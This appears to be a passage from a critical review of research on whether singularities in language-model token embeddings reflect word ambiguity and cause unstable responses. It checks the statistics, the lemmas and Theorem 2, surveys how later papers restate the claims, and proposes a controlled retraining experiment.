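They compared the scores with two counts of meanings. One came from a 2010 competition in sorting the uses of 100 words by meaning. The other came from WordNet, a dictionary database, and covered 62,049 words.

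| Neighbours used | Correlation with competition's count | Correlation with WordNet's count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| 40 | 0.411 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 0.414 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 |

The correlation of 0.424 is moderate and accounts for about 18% of the variation in the number of meanings among the 100 words. All of those words have several meanings, so this comparison cannot show that the score separates ambiguous words from unambiguous ones. The WordNet comparison is broader, but its correlation of 0.085 accounts for less than 1% of the variation and is statistically significant only because there are so many words.

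Jakubowski and colleagues offer two reasons for the weaker result. Their text was too small to give good vectors for most words, and WordNet draws finer distinctions than 50 neighbours could reveal. Both are plausible. But they also say ten neighbours are too few to capture several meanings, even though ten neighbours gave the highest correlation with WordNet.

The score is also an imperfect measure of pinching, because it rises when neighbours are widely scattered as well as when they form separate groups. If all 50 neighbours lay in perpendicular directions, no two would belong to the same group, but the score would be about 35. The five words listed as examples score only 26.7 to 29.0.

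Two other results are more encouraging. The score barely correlated with word frequency, which matters because common words tend to have more meanings. The researchers also grouped each word's neighbours and used the groups to sort 8,915 passages by meaning. Their best version came second among the systems they compared, but it used the nearest 5,000 words, about 4% of the vocabulary. Its success therefore shows that neighbours carry information about meaning, but it doesn't show that the space is pinched at a point.

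Applying the idea to a language model takes a further step, because Jakubowski and colleagues expected less pinching in models that adjust a word's vector to its context. GPT-2's input embeddings don't change with context, but later layers can use the surrounding words to determine which meaning applies, so it is less necessary for the input vector to encode every meaning.

The token test is also badly suited to finding this kind of pinch. The ambiguous word would sit on the pinch point. If the pieces that meet there have the same dimension, the test should reject only at words some distance away, as with two crossing lines. If their dimensions differ, the slope at the pinch point rises gradually, with no sharp corner for the detector to find. For a token at the joint of the drawing pin, the slope would go from about 1.2 at 0.1 cm to 1.8 at 1 cm and 1.9 at 3 cm.

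### Examples without base rates

Robinson and colleagues support the proposal about meanings with examples from the 23 rejections of the fiber bundle hypothesis. "Affect", "monitor" and "wins" can each be a noun or a verb, and "wins" can also begin "winsome". The fragment "aunder" can be part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money.

The only fiber bundle rejection that would survive a correction for the number of tokens is at "Xan", a fragment that isn't mentioned in the discussion of meanings. The list also contains "laughable", "nuance", "Thankfully" and "donor", which are not obviously ambiguous. If we can add any prefix or suffix to a token, as with "aunder", we can find several meanings for almost any token, so an explanation based on multiple meanings would fit any list.

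To judge the examples, we need the base rate, the share of ambiguous tokens in the whole vocabulary. If it were 40%, we would expect about nine ambiguous tokens among 23 chosen at random, and we would need at least 14 for the excess to be significant at the 5% level. Robinson and colleagues name four ambiguous tokens and report no base rate. For a fair count, researchers would mix the rejected tokens with others of similar frequency and ask people to judge their meanings without knowing which had been rejected.

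The same problem affects their claims about grammar. They write that GPT-2's irregular tokens can appear only at the beginning of words, but their list marks only 45 of the 68 entries that way (66%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points). Anyone with the vocabulary file could count how many of GPT-2's tokens must start a word. If the share is between 55% and 77%, the list is no evidence that such tokens are especially irregular.

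The irregular tokens in Llemma and Mistral are reported to be either word starts or word fragments, but most of the vocabulary also fits that description. Pythia's irregular tokens are described as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but about half of the 54 are whole English words or names, including "psychotic", "Austria" and "chairman".

They also write that rejections of the fiber bundle hypothesis are more frequent at larger radii, and that this fits the proposal about meanings. Their table shows the opposite for GPT-2, with 12 rejections at smaller radii and 7 at larger ones, and for all four models combined, with 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones. Only Llemma (one to none) and Mistral (two to one) have more rejections at larger radii. It is also unclear why the proposal would imply more rejections at larger radii, since Jakubowski and colleagues warn that large neighbourhoods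 can be complicated even in a smooth space.

A comparison between Llemma and Mistral is more informative, because the two models have identical vocabularies. "Monitor" has the same dictionary meanings in both, but only Mistral's list of manifold rejections includes it. None of the tokens printed legibly in one model's list appears in the other's. Ambiguity in English is therefore not enough to produce a rejection. Robinson and colleagues attribute the differences to training, which is possible, but lists made up mostly of false alarms would also barely overlap.

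Models from the same family would provide a better comparison. Lee et al. found that the local geometry of tokens is similar across such models. If irregularities come from the language, many of the same tokens should cause rejections in Pythia models of different sizes.

### The prediction about responses

In the abstract of the token paper, Robinson and colleagues also predict that if two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains a token picked out by the test, the response to that prompt "will likely exhibit less stability than the other". In the discussion, they leave the experiment to future work. In June 2026, *A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) still listed checking irregular tokens against behaviour as an open problem.

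"Stability" here could mean that a model gives similar answers when someone runs the same prompt several times, or that its answer changes little when someone replaces a word with a near-synonym. Robinson and colleagues predict instability in both senses, but anyone testing this has to specify which one they are measuring.

It is hard to see how the irregularity would cause the instability. The model receives the same input vector for "affect" in every prompt that contains it. If we moved only the input vectors of the tokens around "affect", its volume-growth curve would change, and the test result might too. But the model's next-token probabilities would stay the same for every prompt that did not contain the moved tokens. The arrangement of the neighbours therefore can't directly influence the response to such a prompt, though it could be a sign of something in training that does.

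A model's sensitivity to small changes in a vector is also separate from the shape of the set of tokens. A model can respond smoothly across the whole embedding space even if the tokens lie on a shape with crossings. Similarly, if the temperature in a park varies smoothly from place to place, someone jogging around a figure-eight path will feel no sudden change at the crossing, because the crossing is a feature of the path and not of the temperature.

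A better argument for the prediction is that if tokens with very different uses lie close together, the model has to change its response quickly over a short distance, which could make it sensitive there. But this depends on the distance between the tokens and on how differently people use them, so it could also happen on a flat sheet.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) linked tokens with similar input embeddings into a network and found that generated text does not move along the links. The next token is not generally a neighbour of the current one in the embedding space, so a model does not have to cross a pinch point to get from one word to another. This gives a reason to doubt that generated text follows a path through irregular places, as some writers imagine.

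### Whether context removes singularities

Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that context cannot remove the singularities at every length, even if it settles which meaning of a word applies. Let T be the token subspace and Tʷ the space of sequences of w tokens. Their Lemma 1 states that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y must be a manifold too. Taking X to be Tʷ⁻¹ and Y to be T, they conclude that if T is not a manifold, then Tʷ⁻¹ and Tʷ cannot both be manifolds. So even if adding tokens to the context removed the singularities at one length, they would return at the next.

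The lemma is false as stated. If X is a line and Y is the dogbone space, which the topologist R. H. Bing constructed in the 1950s, then X and X × Y are both manifolds but Y is not. The product X × Y is ordinary four-dimensional space. Bing's construction starts with a solid shaped roughly like a dog's bone with a loop at each end. Inside it are four thinner copies, tangled together, with four more inside each of those, and so on forever. The points that lie inside a copy at every stage form a collection of arcs, and shrinking each arc to a point gives the dogbone space.

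The proof is circular. It treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a submersion, but submersions are defined only between smooth manifolds, so it already assumes that Y is a smooth manifold.

The argument works if we require smoothness. Suppose Tʷ is a smooth submanifold of the space of all sequences of w vectors, so it has no cusps or crossings. Choose any w − 1 tokens, and map each sequence in Tʷ to the sequence that starts with those tokens and keeps its own last token. This map is smooth, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. A standard theorem says that the image of such a map is a smooth manifold, and here the image is a copy of T. So if T is not smooth, Tʷ is not smooth for any w. This is stronger than the original conclusion, and it suits the token test because that test's null hypothesis concerns smooth spaces.

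Even the repaired result is weak evidence about whether a model can understand an ambiguous word in context. Tʷ contains the input vectors side by side, before any layer has combined them. Later layers could still resolve the prompt's meaning if the map placed every one of its tokens at an irregular point of T.

Poernomo tested the effect of context on responses directly, using the ambiguous sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." The language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote 200 passages to connect this sentence to each of three endings. One ending was neutral, one suggested a financial bank, and one suggested a river. Poernomo scored each passage by whether its embedding was closer to a financial or a riverside reference text, and a negative score meant it was closer to the riverside text.

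| Method of filling the gap | Financial ending | Neutral ending | River ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an ordinary prompt | 0.001 | −0.145 | −0.223 |
| The model's built-in insertion feature | −0.054 | −0.160 | −0.218 |

Both methods put the neutral ending between the other two, so later context influenced how the model used "bank". The neutral ending produced two groups of scores with ordinary prompts but one broad group with the insertion feature, where many of the passages did not make clear which kind of bank was meant. Poernomo did not test the model's input embeddings for irregularities, so the experiment shows that context can settle a word's meaning but does not connect ambiguity with geometry.

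### What Theorem 2 says about the output

Theorem 2 gives conditions for singularities to reach a model's output. Let the token subspace lie inside a smooth manifold of dimension d, let each token have an embedding of ℓ numbers, and let an observer collect m output tokens after a context of w tokens. If

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then a "generic" transformer places a faithful copy of Tʷ in the output, singularities included.

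With enough measurements, we can tell any two inputs apart. The shadow of a loop of wire may cross itself, so that two points of the wire share one point of the shadow. In three dimensions, we can remove any crossing by nudging the wire slightly. In general, more than 2d measurements are enough to separate the points of a d-dimensional shape, except for unlucky choices of measurements. For Mistral, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, the theorem requires at least 97 output tokens.

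The proof relies on a theorem in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, which fixes every input token except the last. Robinson and colleagues extend it to whole sequences in a single sentence, by increasing the dimension of the surrounding manifold. The original theorem also assumes that the model feeds its continuous output back in as the next input. A real model chooses one token at random and feeds back that token's vector, so its next input jumps between points. The output in the theorem consists of measurements such as probabilities, which someone who sees only the generated text would have to estimate by running the same prompt many times.

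"Generic" here means that the theorem holds for a residual set of smooth functions, one that contains the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. Roughly, if the theorem fails for a function, an arbitrarily small change to the function will make it hold. This does not show that it holds for any particular trained model. The irrational numbers form a residual set among the real numbers, yet every ordinary number that a computer stores is rational. Trained transformers are also a very special family of smooth functions, and training may push them towards exceptions, for instance by rewarding them for treating two interchangeable words alike. Some residual sets also have probability zero, so a theorem that holds generically need not hold with high probability.

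Even where the theorem applies, it does not predict unstable responses. The faithful copy it describes is continuous, so nearby inputs give nearby outputs. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* itself states that tokens near each other "result in similar responses". Robinson and colleagues nevertheless introduce Theorem 2 as a set of conditions for unstable outputs. A pinch point remains a pinch point in the output, but it does not make the response jump.

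The theorem also applies only if there is a singularity to preserve. High curvature and uneven density are not singularities, so a rejection that either could have caused does not show that the theorem applies.

An experiment with Llemma 7B comes closest to testing whether irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the model's output. The researchers gave the model each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt, collected 30 output tokens, and recorded the three highest probabilities at each position. This gave 90 numbers per token, from which they estimated dimensions as they had from the embeddings. The two sets of estimates were broadly similar at larger radii, which supports the claim that dimension carries over. But the corners in the embeddings' volume-growth curves were not clearly visible in the curves from the responses. Sampling noise may have hidden them, but the experiment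 gives no support to the claim that irregularities carry over.

### How later papers restate the finding

Several papers have since presented these conjectures as results. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, Carbone (2025) writes that the singularities correspond to words with several meanings, that models are unstable near them, and that this may be one cause of hallucinations. Carbone also says the token paper showed that a transformer's layers preserve the types of singularities. However, Theorem 2 concerns the output of generic transformers, and the token test cannot identify types.

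*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes irregular tokens as junctions where "perturbation reroutes generation", and uses them to support a theory about how errors build up in long answers. But Robinson and colleagues perturbed no tokens and generated no text. Poernomo writes that prompts containing singular tokens yield "measurably less stable continuations", though nobody had reported such a measurement. Elsewhere, Poernomo says more carefully that points where the space is not a manifold are only candidates for places where a text could continue in different ways.

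Other papers stay closer to the evidence. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) says that input embeddings "can contain singularities and non-constant local dimension", and makes no claim about meanings or behaviour. Manson (2025) points out in *Curved Inference* that the test concerns fixed input vectors, and that singularities among them may or may not persist as a model processes a prompt. Manson proposes following irregular tokens through many prompts to find out.

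In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) also limits the finding to the input embeddings and models the vectors in later layers as lying on a smooth manifold. This division is reasonable in principle, but Mabrok's formal hypothesis also places the token embeddings on a smooth manifold at the input. That is possible for any finite set of points, because the hypothesis sets no minimum reach. For the same reason, the finding that the later layers' curvature is consistent with a smooth manifold does not show that the vectors in those layers lie on one.

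### An experiment that could support a cause

Researchers could start by comparing irregular tokens with ordinary ones. For each token that the test rejects, they could choose several controls with similar frequency, embedding length and number of meanings, matched on whether they start a word. They could then write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they use the token or a near-synonym. To check that both prompts in a pair mean the same thing, they could follow *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025), which combined manual review with rules for filtering out faulty syntax and a minimum similarity score from a separate embedding model.

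False alarms would weaken this comparison. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power at the 5% level, we need about 64 tokens in each group. But if only 18 of GPT-2's 68 rejections are real, the average difference shrinks to about a quarter of its true size, and we need roughly 900 tokens in each group. Finding no difference with 68 would be very weak evidence that there is none. Using only rejections that survive a correction would avoid this dilution, but GPT-2 has only two.

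Matching also cannot rule out every other difference between the groups. To show that multiple meanings cause irregularities, researchers would have to change the meanings and see whether the geometry changes. They could do this by training a small model several times on altered text:

1. Choose a few hundred ambiguous words and assign them at random to two groups.
2. In one group, replace each word with a separate token for each meaning, so that a financial "bank" and a river "bank" get different vectors.
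3. In the other group, split each word's occurrences into tokens of the same sizes at random, ignoring meaning.
4. Train the model on this text from several random starting points, and do the same with the unaltered text.

The random split matters because splitting a word also makes each new token rarer. If rarity affects the geometry, it should do so in both groups, so any difference between them should come from the meanings. The experiment should measure the largest rise in slope near each word, including at its neighbours, because the test can miss a pinch point at the word itself. Counting rejections would waste most of the data, since the test rejects only about one token in a thousand.

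Before training, the researchers should publish the words, the range of distances, the analysis and the smallest effect that would count. They might predict that splitting by meaning will reduce the average rise by at least a third more than splitting at random. That prediction could fail, unlike an explanation fitted afterwards to a list of rejected tokens.

The same models could help to test the prediction about responses, but giving each meaning its own token also removes ambiguity from the prompt, which might make responses more stable even if the geometry played no role. To support a role for the geometry, researchers would also need a change in training that makes the space around some tokens more regular without separating their meanings. If responses to prompts with those tokens became more stable than responses to prompts with matched controls, that would be evidence for the link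 predicted in the abstract.
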